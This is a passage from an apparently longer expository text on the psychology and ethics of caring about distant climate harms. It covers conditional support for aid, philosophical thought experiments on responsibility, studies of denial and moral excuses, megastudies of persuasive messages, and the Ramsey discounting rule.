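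Most support for increasing ordinary foreign aid is conditional. In the 2023 survey, 62 percent wanted their country to give more, but only 17 percent wanted this unconditionally. Among those with conditions, 73 percent wanted to be sure that the money would reach people in need, and 48 percent wanted other rich countries to give more too. In the Ohio model, the first condition concerns *s*, the share of the benefit that a household expects a scheme to deliver, so people who insist on it are not necessarily giving foreigners less weight.

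### Why majorities have not produced the policies

People may support generous policies because doing so feels good as long as the policies seem unlikely to happen, a feeling economists call warm glow. Fabre tested this by telling a random half of his respondents about real negotiations, such as those on a levy on shipping emissions. The information raised the share who thought large transfers to poor countries were likely from 33 to about 40 percent. Support rose by about 1 point, when it should have fallen if it had been mostly warm glow. However, most people still thought the transfers unlikely, so the experiment does not show how they would react to an actual bill.

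Support also depends on who pays. Among the proposals in the survey, it ranged from 81 percent for a minimum tax on billionaires to 53 percent for an aviation levy that would raise ticket prices by 30 percent. When Fabre asked whether people's *own* taxes should go towards solving global problems, 41 percent agreed and 28 percent disagreed. Support for the global scheme was 5 points lower among respondents who understood that it would make petrol more expensive.

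Poverty abroad is seldom on people's minds when they vote. Before respondents knew what the survey was about, Fabre asked some of them about their concerns or wishes, and 31 percent mentioned money or the cost of living. When he asked others to name the greatest injustice, about 3 percent mentioned global inequality. Adding an international tax on millionaires to a political programme, with part of the revenue going to poor countries, raised the programme's chance of being chosen by 4 points, and cutting development aid lowered it by the same amount. Those effects are only slightly smaller than the average for the national policies he tested, but a party could easily offset them with a popular promise on prices or healthcare.

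This helps explain why governments can cut aid when most voters say they want more of it. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. A voter may regret such a cut and still choose the party that made it, because she cares more about her rent. Fabre suggests that politicians also underestimate public support, as the public itself does. He found that the median respondent underestimated support for the global scheme in their own country by 16 points.

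## Why does climate harm rarely feel like wrongdoing?

People usually feel more obliged to put right a harm they caused than to relieve one they had nothing to do with. A household that backs its car into a neighbour's fence will normally pay for the repair without asking whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The same household would probably see a payment for flood defences in Pakistan as charity, although its car has added very slightly to the flooding. In the model of the Ohio household, feeling responsible would lower *k*, the number of strangers' dollars the household trades for one of its own. People can therefore care about foreigners as much as compatriots and still respond weakly to climate harms, because they don't think they are doing anything wrong.

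### Jack and Jill's bicycle

The philosopher Dale Jamieson argues that climate change doesn't fit the ordinary idea of wrongdoing well. In a typical wrong, one person intentionally harms another, both people and the harm are easy to identify, and everything happens close together in time and place. *Climate Change, Responsibility, and Justice* (Jamieson, 2010) starts with a wrong of this kind and then varies it.

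| What Jack does | What is missing compared with an ordinary theft |
|---|---|
| Steals Jill's bicycle on purpose | Nothing |
| Takes one part of it, while strangers independently take the others until the bicycle is gone | A single culprit |
| Takes one part from each of many bicycles, including Jill's | A single victim with a large loss |
| Orders a used bicycle, which starts a chain of events that costs Jill hers on another continent | Intent, and nearness in place |
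| Uses up materials needed to make bicycles, centuries before Jill is born | Intent, and nearness in time |
| Along with many strangers, sets off events that stop many future people elsewhere from ever having bicycles | All of these |

Each change to the story of Jack stealing Jill's bicycle gives him an excuse. If a group of strangers strips the bicycle, Jill loses as much as before, but Jack took only a pedal and can say that the rest would have gone anyway. If he takes one bolt from each of a thousand bicycles, he steals as much in total, but no owner has much to complain about. If he orders a used bicycle and Jill's is stolen as a result, he has only made a purchase, and most people would blame the thief. If he lived centuries before Jill, he took nothing from her because she never had a bicycle, and she cannot confront him. When all these changes are combined, the loss looks like a side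 effect of people living their lives.

Jamieson (2015), in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, compares driving to work to many people each tossing an invisible speck into a blender. A man drinks the mixture and dislikes the chalky taste. If you had tossed in a speck, you might accept that you were slightly responsible, but you would find it hard to feel so. The real chain of causes is harder to follow, and nobody could trace a flooded house to one drive. A molecule of carbon dioxide from an exhaust pipe will probably dissolve in the ocean or enter plants or soil within about five years, while other molecules return to the air.

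The bicycle series is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how people actually react. Jamieson says in a note that he assumes the sense of urgency fades as the cases move away from ordinary theft, and that this assumption deserves investigation. The cases also change several things at once. Buying a used bicycle removes both intent and nearness, and the last two cases replace a theft with the lack of something people never had. Researchers could show each case to a different random group and ask how wrong Jack's behaviour is, but they would have to keep the size of the loss the same.

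### Bicycles or fireworks?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks the bicycle examples are misleading. In *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm* (2013), he instead compares high emissions to throwing fireworks over poor parts of town. Having your roof catch fire is much worse than going without a bicycle. Someone who throws fireworks for fun may not know whose house he will hit and may not want to hit any, but most people would call him reckless. If Gardiner is right, Jack seems to have done little wrong in the last case partly because bicycles are trivial, and people already have the moral ideas they need to judge high emissions.

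Both philosophers accept that how people see their emissions is an empirical question. *Revisiting the Psychology of Denial Concerning Low-Carbon Behaviors* (Stoll-Kleemann and O'Riordan, 2020) reports a 2017 survey that asked 1,032 people in Germany who was responsible for climate change and let them choose several answers. About 70 percent chose developed countries, business and industry, or society as a whole. About 60 percent chose politicians, and 52 percent chose each individual person.

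Half the sample therefore connected climate change with people like themselves, which is more than we would expect from the bicycle cases. But the question did not separate causing a harm from deserving blame for it. Jamieson gives the example of Jack, who breaks Jill's model aeroplane during a seizure and so causes the damage without being to blame for it. Some of the 52 percent may have thought of their own emissions in that way.

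People who think of themselves as moral are also only slightly more supportive of climate activism. Misch, Kristen-Antonow and Paulus (2021), in *A question of morals*, surveyed 537 Germans about Fridays for Future, the school strike movement. People who saw being moral as more important to who they are approved of the movement more, but the correlation was weak (0.21). Approval correlated twice as strongly (0.42) with how dramatic they thought the consequences of climate change would be. If most people saw climate change as a question of right and wrong, we would expect a closer link with moral identity, although some people with a strong moral identity presumably objected to pupils skipping school.

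Gardiner has another explanation of why driving feels innocent. People hand many of their responsibilities to governments, and the better governments perform, the less citizens notice those responsibilities. He imagines that every police officer in upstate New York resigns. Few people elsewhere would feel bound to patrol the streets of Albany. They would expect the authorities to act, and if the authorities failed, their main duty would be to pressure or replace them. On this view, a driver has the moral concepts she needs but has delegated the problem to institutions that have not solved it. If she has done wrong, it is mainly by tolerating their failure.

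People have come to see a distant, shared harm as their own wrongdoing before. In a 1791 pamphlet that Jamieson quotes, the British abolitionist William Fox told readers that eating a pound of slave-grown sugar amounted to eating two ounces of human flesh. Each sugar buyer was one of many, did not intend the cruelty and would never meet the victims. The comparison with climate change is limited because most emissions have no villain as obvious as the slave owners.

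### Six psychological obstacles

In 2012 the psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff drew on research into moral judgement to propose six reasons why climate change fails to trigger it.

| Obstacle | How it would weaken moral judgement |
|---|---|
| Abstractness and complexity | People mostly sense wrongs intuitively, but climate change takes effort to understand |
| Unintended harm | People are lenient about harm that nobody meant to do |
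| Guilt | People who would have to blame themselves look for reasons not to |
| Uncertainty | Doubt about the outcome leaves room for wishful thinking |
| Moral tribalism | Climate change has become one political side's cause, and its campaigners seldom appeal to the other side's values |
| Distance | The victims live far away or in the future and belong to other groups |

Distance is the explanation researchers have tested most thoroughly, and it seems to matter less than Markowitz and Shariff supposed. Attempts to make climate change feel closer barely change what people do, and people in most countries favour their compatriots only mildly.

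The experiments on named victims test part of the claim about abstractness. Naming a victim makes little or no difference to how much people give. However, naming a flood victim makes only the harm concrete. Readers still have to work out how their own cars contributed, and Jamieson considers that connection the hardest part to grasp.

The results on moral tribalism are more favourable. Enke and colleagues found that left and right disagree less about environmental spending when the benefits are local. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whom Jamieson also quotes, makes a related point about which acts provoke outrage. He joked that millions would protest if eating kittens caused climate change, and he writes that every society has moral rules about food and sex but none has rules about atmospheric chemistry.

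The evidence on uncertainty and unintended harm is thinner. Some of Cropper and colleagues' respondents chose to save lives now because they expected better technology to save people later, which may be wishful thinking or a reasonable forecast. When Stoll-Kleemann added the idea that unintended harm is blameless to a questionnaire, few respondents gave it much weight. People may still rely on this idea without noticing, because they don't need to defend themselves until someone accuses them.

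### A town that knew

The remaining obstacle is guilt, which would lead concerned people to avoid thinking about climate change because it reflects badly on them. In *Living in Denial* (2011), the sociologist Kari Norgaard describes seeing this in a rural Norwegian community she calls Bygdaby, where she lived during the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001. Many local businesses depended on snow and ice, and residents noticed that both were declining. Yet they did not write letters to the editor, pressure politicians or use less fossil fuel.

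The people Norgaard interviewed did not lack information. In the excerpt *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, a teacher tells her, "We live in one way, and we think in another." A student called Vigdis was often afraid of global warming, but had to make herself sit down and think about it. Norgaard calls this a double reality, in which people go on with ordinary life despite knowing things that ought to disturb it. She adapted the idea from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who used "psychic numbing" to describe survivors of Hiroshima and later everyone who lives with the threat of nuclear war.

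Norgaard's main claim is that people keep up denial together, which she calls socially organised denial. Communities teach their members what to notice and what to ignore, much as good manners teach people to overlook a guest's mistake. Hulme, in *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'*, reports that climate change aroused guilt, helplessness and fear of the future in Bygdaby. Residents had an extra reason for guilt because oil had made Norway rich. Harding (2015), in a review of *Living in Denial*, observes that they had no interest in deceiving others but many motives to deceive themselves.

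The same residents were active in other causes that concerned the wider world, which is the best evidence against simple indifference. Neither selfishness nor distance easily explains why they would campaign for strangers but stay quiet about warming. Guilt could explain it, because they were among those causing climate change. So could helplessness, since other causes may have offered something useful to do. Both feelings appear in Norgaard's interviews. "People want to protect themselves a bit," one resident said, holding his hands in front of his eyes, while a student thought many people told themselves that they couldn't do anything about it. A study of one community without a comparison group cannot show which feeling came first.

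### Excuses and behaviour

Stoll-Kleemann, O'Riordan and Jaeger held focus groups in Switzerland for a 2001 study and found that most participants felt a conflict between what they believed about the climate and how they lived. Participants eased it with four kinds of argument:

- changing their habits would cost them more than it would help others;
- they did not want to give up a comfortable way of life;
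- the government served business interests and would not act;
- technology or regulation would solve the problem.

Stoll-Kleemann and O'Riordan interpreted their 2017 survey using the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. In this theory, people normally live up to their standards by blaming themselves when they fall short, but certain excuses stop the self-blame. Bandura described eight of these excuses, and the researchers found five of them in the written answers.

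| Excuse | Times it appeared |
|---|---|
| Others, such as politicians or companies, are responsible | 397 |
| Money, time, jobs or social life justify the behaviour | 262 |
| The harm is exaggerated or unreal | 148 |
| One person among billions makes no difference | 111 |
| Others, such as China or the very rich, are worse | 41 |

The researchers did not find either of the two excuses that target victims, which are treating them as less than human and blaming them for their own suffering. This fits the idea that people care about those affected but do not accept blame. Respondents also expressed more distrust of government and less faith in technology than the Swiss had.

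Some of these "excuses" may be true. People who say that politicians have failed are often right, and Stoll-Kleemann and O'Riordan admit that they could not clearly distinguish shifting responsibility from assigning it correctly. One student wrote that they would love to use green electricity but could not afford it. According to the researchers, green electricity in Germany costs about as much as ordinary electricity on average, but the student may not have known that.

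A questionnaire can show whether people who make excuses for high-carbon habits behave differently. In *Development and Validation of a Scale to Assess Moral Disengagement* (Stoll-Kleemann, Franikowski and Nicolai, 2023), 174 German adults rated nine statements excusing habits such as flying and eating meat, and reported their past behaviour and their intentions. A general tendency to make moral excuses accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in past low-carbon behaviour and 7 percent of the variation in intentions. Adding the climate excuses raised these figures to 16 and 37 percent. A test of people's ability to reason about moral dilemmas predicted neither, but the test was unreliable in this sample.

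Average agreement with the excuses was low, so most respondents did not openly endorse them. The study also relied on people's own reports at a single moment, so it cannot show whether the excuses came before or after the decision. Someone who has no intention of giving up flights will naturally agree that flying is excusable, which would produce the same correlation. *Psychological Self-Protection in the Face of Climate Change* (Wullenkord, 2021) also links defensive thinking to less environmental behaviour, but it is similarly unclear which leads to which. Experiments can better test whether temptation produces excuses. In an online experiment in *When the Damage is Done* (Kilian and Mann, 2020), participants tended towards self-serving moral reasoning about a product with a poor social and environmental record.

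### Self-deception or helplessness?

Gardiner (2006) argues in *A Perfect Moral Storm* that the structure of climate change invites reasoning that makes the harm seem less like wrongdoing, because three difficulties occur together. First, countries can free-ride, benefiting from other countries' emissions cuts without making their own. Second, people alive now enjoy the benefits of emissions and leave most of the harm to later generations, who cannot bargain with them or punish them. Third, existing moral and political theories give poor guidance on problems of this length and scale.

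Gardiner argues that today's rich have much to gain from believing they need not act, and that nobody is in a position to object. He calls the result moral corruption, meaning a distortion of how people talk and think about the problem. They may dwell on its complexity, for example, or put their hopes in a distant technical fix. He later stressed that he was more interested in protecting public debate than in blaming individuals. That makes the argument fairer but harder to test, since almost any convenient opinion could count as corruption.

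People who say "Nothing I do makes any difference" may be truly helpless, or they may be deceiving themselves. The guarantee that would distinguish a distrustful household from a selfish one would also distinguish these two groups, because a helpless person will join a scheme that clearly works and binds everybody, while a self-deceiver will find a new objection. The voting game and the carbon tax video described earlier suggest that many people are helpless rather than self-deceiving.

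Researchers could also test for self-interest by randomly telling some people that a carbon tax would cost them $500 a year and others that they would gain $500, then asking both groups whether such taxes reduce emissions. Both groups would have the same evidence about emissions, so if the first group were more sceptical, self-interest would be shaping their beliefs. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues paid people for correct answers, a weaker test because it could expose only deliberate excuses.

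Avoiding information is a clearer sign of self-protection. Misch and colleagues cite research in which people who cared more about environmental issues were sometimes less likely to ask about a product's environmental impact before buying it, probably to avoid feeling bad. Helplessness does not explain this well, because a shopper who learns that a product is harmful can decide not to buy it.

Another sign is the selective use of moral reasons. Gardiner describes people who give a strong moral reason for one course of action while ignoring others that the same reason supports better. For example, a man who opposes climate spending because the money would do more good for the poor today, but who also opposes aid to the poor, is probably not moved by the reason he gives. Respondents in the German survey complained about other people's luxurious lifestyles more often than the Swiss had in 2001,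 and fewer admitted that they did not want to change their own. Their complaints may be partly accurate, since the rich do emit more.

The Germans' answers suggest both motives. Ninety-one percent would turn off unneeded lights and 52 percent would cut long journeys or stop flying, but fewer than half would eat less meat or give up driving. If they had believed that individual action was useless, they would have had no climate reason to turn off lights, though doing so also saves money. They were less willing to make changes that required bigger sacrifices, which looks like self-interest. Some of the difficulty was outside their control, because public transport in rural Germany is poor.

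One respondent drove almost 100 kilometres to work because of the rents in Munich, and said the train would take four to five hours a day. Such a person can do little about the commute without cheaper housing or faster trains. The same respondent admitted to eating quite a bit of meat, and wrote, "although I know better, I find myself violating my own desires." Neither helplessness nor self-deception explains the meat eating, but Gardiner also allows that people can see that something is wrong and still not want to stop.

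## Can messages change how much people care?

People respond weakly to climate harms partly because of beliefs and feelings, such as doubt that a policy works or unease about their own emissions. A message might change these more easily than it could change someone's income or job. Psychologists used to test such messages mostly one at a time, but since 2024 they have published several very large experiments that test many at once. Most of the successful messages had small effects. The experiments did little to test whether messages make people care more about victims in other countries.

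### How an intervention tournament works

Suppose one study finds that a text about local floods makes 200 students in Ohio more willing to sign a petition, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.4. Another finds that a patriotic text makes 1,000 German adults more supportive of a carbon tax, with a *d* of 0.15. The larger effect doesn't necessarily mean the flood text is more persuasive, because students may be easier to persuade than other adults, and signing a petition is easier than accepting a tax. Publication bias may also have favoured the smaller study. A meta-analysis can average such studies, but it can't remove the differences in their participants and questions.

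In an intervention tournament, or megastudy, researchers test all the messages in one experiment. They randomly assign each participant to one message or to a control group, then ask everyone the same questions, so they can rank the messages directly. They also report the messages that failed. Sharing a control group means they need fewer participants. The largest climate tournament tested 11 messages with 12 groups of about 5,000 people, whereas 11 separate experiments of the same precision would have needed 22 groups.

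The method has its own weaknesses. If the control group happens to be unusually unconcerned, every message will look effective. The top-ranked message usually owes part of its estimated effect to chance, so its true effect is probably smaller. Each theory is also tested with one text or exercise, and a badly written text can make a sound theory look false.

### Eleven messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest tournament. Researchers around the world proposed 36 messages or exercises that took no more than five minutes, and the team merged similar ones and kept 11. Between July 2022 and July 2023 they tested these on 59,440 people in 63 countries, while a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The table shows the most effective message for each outcome.

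| Outcome | Measure | Most effective message | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Agreement with four statements, from 0 to 100 | An exercise to reduce psychological distance | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy | Agreement with nine policies, from 0 to 100 | A letter to a child | 2.6 points |
| Sharing information | Willingness to post a tip about eating less meat and dairy | Alarming facts meant to cause negative emotions | 12.1 percent |
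| Planting trees | Pages of a tedious task, each of which paid for a real tree | None | None |

The distance exercise was more thorough than the short texts in many earlier experiments. Participants read about two recent disasters in their own region, which for Americans were the 2021 heatwave and hurricanes Harvey and Irma. They chose from a list which parts of their lives climate change affects, then learned that it affects all of them. They then described how climate change would affect their friends, family and community.

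Participants thought of a child under five and wrote the child a letter, imagining the child reading it in 2055 as an adult with a family. They described what they had done to protect the planet and how they wanted future generations to remember them.

Both exercises had small effects, partly because average belief was already about 86 out of 100 and average policy support about 72. The climate policy videos described earlier raised support for a carbon tax by much more, but they explained the policy that the researchers then asked about.

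A message about other people's concern had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing. Participants guessed how many of their compatriots consider climate change a global emergency, then saw the real poll result (65 percent in the United States). People tend to underestimate one another's concern, so the true figure should have encouraged those who cooperate when others do. But the message showed only that others were worried, not that they would pay, so this is only a partial test.

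### Who changed their minds?

The messages raised support for climate policy mostly among people whose initial belief in climate change was moderate or high. Only the letter raised it at nearly every level of belief. The alarming facts reduced policy support among people whose initial belief was below about 65 out of 100, though they made even some sceptics more willing to share information.

Changing beliefs was somewhat easier. The gains were largest among people who were uncertain, and the distance exercise also persuaded some who scored below 35. The researchers didn't ask people how much they believed before the message and had to estimate it, so these patterns are less certain than the averages.

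Vlasceanu and colleagues report that the best messages had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other rich Western countries than in the world as a whole. Results for individual countries are less certain. A message about the scientific consensus on climate change raised policy support by 9 percent in Romania but lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. The study divided 411 Romanians among 12 groups, so only about 34 would have read that message. Testing 11 messages on four outcomes in 63 countries gives 2,772 results, and about 140 of them would look statistically significant by chance even if no message worked anywhere.

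### Why no message led to more trees

To plant a tree, participants had to look through a page of 60 numbers and mark those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could complete up to eight pages or stop at any time. About half completed all eight, which limited how much a message could raise the total. The distance exercise, the letter, the alarming facts and an appeal to work together all reduced the number of trees planted.

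These four messages took the longest to complete, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent on the message, five other messages seemed to increase tree planting. But this analysis was exploratory and could mislead, because people who care about the climate may both read more slowly and plant more trees.

Vivid descriptions of the harm may also make planting a tree seem futile. People might feel that they have done their part once they have supported a policy or shared a tip, but this seems less likely because, in every group, those who supported climate policies more also planted more trees. In a separate experiment, neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict how the messages would affect tree planting.

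### The climate or the hungry?

Cutler and colleagues tested the same 11 messages with another task, given to people in six of the countries who had already finished the tree task. In each of 24 rounds, participants could rest and earn 3 credits, or click a set number of boxes within ten seconds to earn between 4 and 20. The researchers adjusted the number of boxes to each person's clicking speed. Resting also took ten seconds, so nobody could finish sooner by choosing it. In half the rounds the credits became a donation to a charity that "prevents climate change by reducing carbon emissions", and in the other half to one that "prevents starvation by providing food".

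Without a message, people worked slightly more often for the food charity. Three messages removed this preference:

- the distance exercise raised the share of rounds in which people worked for the climate, relative to food, by 3.6 percentage points;
- the alarming facts raised it by 3.1 points;
- a text that presented climate action as patriotic raised it by 2.8 points.

Only the distance exercise and the patriotic text also had consistent effects when the researchers used a mathematical model to estimate how much each person's motivation fell as the effort increased.

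These gains compare work for the climate charity with work for the hunger charity, so a message would produce the same result if it made people work less for the hungry and no more for the climate. The evidence for each message is also fairly weak. The researchers excluded almost half of the 5,866 people who reached the task, mostly for missing too many rounds. They also tested 11 messages without using a stricter test for significance, which makes a chance result more likely.

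Distance does not easily explain the preference for the food charity, because most people who face starvation live far from Sweden, Britain and the United States, which supplied 62 percent of the participants. If geographic or social distance were the main obstacle to helping, these participants should have been reluctant to work for the food charity too. British donors show a similar preference in real life, giving 11 percent of their donations to overseas aid and disaster relief and 7 percent to conservation, the environment and heritage.

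Cutler and colleagues suggest that starvation may feel less distant because its effects seem more certain or are already happening. If so, time and uncertainty would still be obstacles, but the researchers did not measure how distant either problem felt. A simpler explanation is that a donor can see what food will achieve, whereas a small cut in emissions helps no identifiable person. In the Ohio model, this would mean a lower *s* for the climate charity. Participants in Nigeria, who made up 22 percent of the sample, may also have known people who were hungry. The study did not compare countries, so it cannot show whether the preference was weaker among Swedes.

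### Imagining the future

The letter to a child also did well in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), which compared 17 messages and exercises. The researchers recruited 7,624 Americans who already believed in climate change. They asked participants about their plans to take 12 kinds of climate action, such as driving less or volunteering, how much difference each action would make if many people took it, and how willing they were to share news articles and petitions.

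The letter improved all three. The most effective exercise for plans asked participants to imagine themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. The most effective exercise for sharing asked them to write comments on why news headlines mattered to people they knew, and it made them 16 percent more willing to share the articles on social media. They had just written about those same headlines, but they also became more willing to share petitions they had not commented on. The researchers describe the strongest effects as small to medium.

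Thirteen of the 17 messages strengthened people's belief that climate action makes a difference, but only six made them plan to do more. Information about personal carbon footprints, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and WWF promote, was among the messages that changed beliefs without changing plans. Doubt about whether actions work may therefore be only part of what holds people back. But participants were judging what would happen if many people acted, so they could still have thought their own contribution was pointless.

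None of the exercises that were mainly about the future made climate change feel closer in time, place or social group. They seem to have worked through emotions such as anger, or by making people more confident that they could act. This adds to the doubts that the pooled experiments raised about the role of distance. The distance exercise in the 63-country tournament may also have worked because it was vivid and personal, rather than because it made climate change feel closer.

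Critics questioned the decision to study only people who believe in climate change. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, responded that mobilising the majority may be more effective than trying to change the minds of the roughly 14 percent who deny it. That may be true of campaigns in general, but the results are little evidence of how sceptics would react. The sample also included more liberals than conservatives.

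### Purity, patriotism and party

One remedy for what Markowitz and Shariff call moral tribalism is moral reframing, or presenting a cause in terms of values the audience already holds. American conservatives tend to give more weight than liberals to purity and sanctity, so a campaign aimed at them could describe pollution as a stain on a sacred landscape instead of an injustice to the poor.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) had 31,324 American participants and compared 16 new messages with a letter to a child. A control group watched a video about tying knots. The researchers then gave everyone opportunities to campaign, contact politicians, donate and change their habits.

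| Outcome | Most effective message | Gain over the control group | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public campaigning, such as joining a march or newsletter | Successful campaigns and the happiness of taking part | 10 points | 0.30 |
| Political action, such as signing a petition | Successful campaigns and the happiness of taking part | 6 points | 0.16 |
| Financial action, such as donating or changing banks | Keeping America's natural treasures pure and sacred | 6 points | 0.21 |
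| Changing habits, such as flying less | Correcting mistakes about what climate change costs households | 6 points | 0.26 |

The purity message used phrases such as "spoiling the purity of our national parks". It also had the largest effect on financial action among Republicans (*d* = 0.23), while most of the other messages had little effect on them. This supports moral reframing, although the message may have appealed to Republicans as much for its focus on American parks as for its focus on purity.

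The patriotic text, which presented protecting nature as a way to preserve the American way of life, had a narrower effect. It was the most effective text at getting people to write letters to their political representatives, which the researchers delivered. It increased the odds of writing by 27 percent, which would bring the share who wrote from 41 percent in the control group to about 47 percent. The effect was almost identical when the researchers counted only letters in favour of climate action.

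Letting people choose which moral value a message appealed to did not help much. In the tournament by Sinclair and colleagues, participants picked the value that mattered most to them and read a message linking it to climate change. They became more convinced that climate action makes a difference and slightly more willing to share articles, but did not plan to do more.

Many of the actions in the study by Goldwert and colleagues were commitments, which cost nothing to make. The purity message also raised real donations to environmental organisations, by 7 percent of the largest possible gift (*d* = 0.18). But the researchers supplied the money, so this result doesn't show how much people would give from their own pockets. Dropout rates also varied between messages. The main results for the three messages in the table held after the researchers adjusted for this, but some of the smaller effects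 did not.

### Did the lake freeze?

Presenting climate data differently may make people care more, even without an appeal to their emotions or values. Climate change raises average temperatures slowly, and the trend is hard to notice among ordinary warm and cold winters. A yes-or-no display shows a simple fact about each year instead of its temperature, such as whether the local lake froze.

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told Americans about a fictional winter town whose residents skate on the lake. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trends in the two graphs equally strong. On a scale from 1 to 10, the lake group (387 people) rated the impact of climate change on the town at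 7.5, compared with 6.6 in the temperature group (379 people; *d* = 0.40). The lake group even perceived a larger change in temperature than the temperature group did.

The effect was slightly larger (*d* = 0.49) with real data from five lakes, which the researchers chose for their strong trends. It also remained when they added a trend line to the temperature graph, so people had not simply failed to see that temperatures were rising.

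The lake graph seems to work partly by making a gradual change look sudden. If the chance that a lake freezes falls evenly from 90 percent to 10 percent over 80 years, the graph starts with nearly all frozen winters and ends with nearly all ice-free ones. A temperature graph with the same trend looks like a slowly rising cloud of dots. In another experiment, 73 percent of people who saw the lake graph thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures, although neither graph contained one. People who thought they had seen a shift also rated the impact higher.

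This raises a question of honesty, because the graph is accurate but gives a false impression of sudden change. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph where possible. Yes-or-no data can also hide a change. If a town's lake still freezes every year, the graph will show no change even if the winters have warmed by several degrees.

The researchers measured only what people thought of the impact on one town. They did not test whether the graphs make anyone act, or whether the effect lasts when people see them repeatedly.

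### Do the effects last?

Most tournaments measure a message's effect within minutes. Goldwert and colleagues invited participants to a second survey two weeks later and found no difference between any of the message groups and the control group. Only about a quarter replied, and the researchers caution that the sample was too small to detect lasting effects reliably.

The follow-up was still large enough for a rough judgement. Its 8,161 respondents would have formed groups of about 450, which would almost certainly be enough to detect a *d* of 0.30, the largest effect in the original survey, but would miss a *d* of 0.1 about two-thirds of the time. So the strongest effects probably shrank a good deal within two weeks, though they may not have disappeared. The respondents were also younger on average, and some of the questions were different.

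Repeated messages may work better. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* compared people who received moral arguments for climate action with a control group. Those who received the arguments recorded civic and political actions, such as talking about climate change or joining a campaign, at a 34 percent higher rate. But they recorded at least one such action on only 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 in the control group. Participants recorded their own actions, so the difference may partly reflect more careful recording by those who received the arguments.

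Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026), in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, gave 31 university students in the Netherlands six weeks of interactive lessons, and surveyed them before and after the course and again three months later. The lessons increased climate advocacy, activism and civic participation, and strengthened four of the 12 psychological factors they targeted. The control group had only 27 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A campaign also could not easily give a six-week course to millions of voters.

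It is also unclear how often people act on what they tell researchers. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of messages that present environmental problems as health problems, found 24 studies with results on behaviour, but only 10 measured what people actually did. The six studies that asked about sustainable habits, such as using public transport, measured only intentions, and none found that health messages had a significant effect. Sinclair and colleagues had planned to record whether participants opened the petitions, but lost some of the data because of a programming error.

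Small effects can still matter if a message is cheap. If a campaign reached a million people and persuaded 6 percent of them to write to a politician, it would produce 60,000 letters. But people in a paid survey read the whole message and can write immediately afterward, while most people who see it online will scroll past it.

### Concern for whom?

A message can raise concern about climate change without raising concern about its distant victims. In the 63-country tournament, participants rated claims, such as that climate change is a serious threat to humanity, and policies, such as carbon taxes and better public transport. None of the nine policies involved sending money abroad. Scores would rise whether a participant became afraid for her own house or worried about families in Bangladesh.

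Several of the most successful messages were about people close to the participants. The distance exercise was about how climate change would affect their community, and the patriotic and purity messages were about their country. In the Ohio model, such messages might persuade the household that it faces more damage at home without changing the weight *w* it gives to the same damage in Pakistan.

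The letter-writing exercise comes closer to raising concern for distant people, because the letter is meant to be read decades from now. But participants wrote to a child they could picture, and in the American tournaments to one they knew personally. The exercise may work because it makes them think about someone they already love instead of an abstract future. Their willingness to protect that child may not extend to unrelated people in 2055, let alone to foreigners.

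In an experiment by Sinclair and colleagues, imagining a fictional character in a bad climate future made people plan to do more for the climate, though the effect was smaller than when they imagined themselves in it. This is modest evidence that thinking about a stranger's future can motivate people, but we can't tell from plans to drive less whether they wanted to protect strangers or themselves.

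Messages about responsibility for other people's suffering did worse. In the tournament by Goldwert and colleagues, a text about Americans' shared responsibility for past emissions had no detectable effect on any outcome. A text about how children, the elderly and the poor would suffer most despite having contributed least was less effective than the message about successful campaigns. That text also contained frightening predictions, so its weak result does not show that people are indifferent to injustice. The earlier exercise in which Germans took an Indian flood victim's perspective did not make them more willing to help either.

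The food charity was the only outcome in these tournaments that measured direct help for people in need. The successful messages shifted effort away from it, relative to the climate charity. The two causes overlap, since climate change makes some people hungry. But if the messages had worked by directing attention to distant victims, it isn't obvious why they would have favoured the charity that cuts emissions over the one that feeds people.

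## Is it wrong to give distant harms less weight?

On most measures, people in rich countries give future lives and foreign strangers somewhat less weight than they give people close to them, but this doesn't settle whether they are wrong to do so. Governments face the same question whenever they choose a discount rate to compare the cost of a sea wall today with the flooding it would prevent in 2100. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), researchers choose this rate, and their choice reflects a view about fairness between generations.

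### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually start from a rule that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

- *r* is the discount rate for money, or more exactly for the goods and services that people consume.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the percentage by which a person's wellbeing loses weight each year only because it comes later.
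- *g* is the yearly growth in average consumption per person.
- η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

The best-known dispute over how much to discount future climate harms was between Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, and the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Stern called for deep emissions cuts straight away, while Nordhaus preferred to start slowly.

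| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1 percent | 1.5 percent |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| *g* | 1.3 percent | 2 percent |
| *r* | 1.4 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years | $249,000 | $4,700 |

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-run discount rate at 4.5 percent, which is what his δ and η give if growth slows to 1.5 percent.

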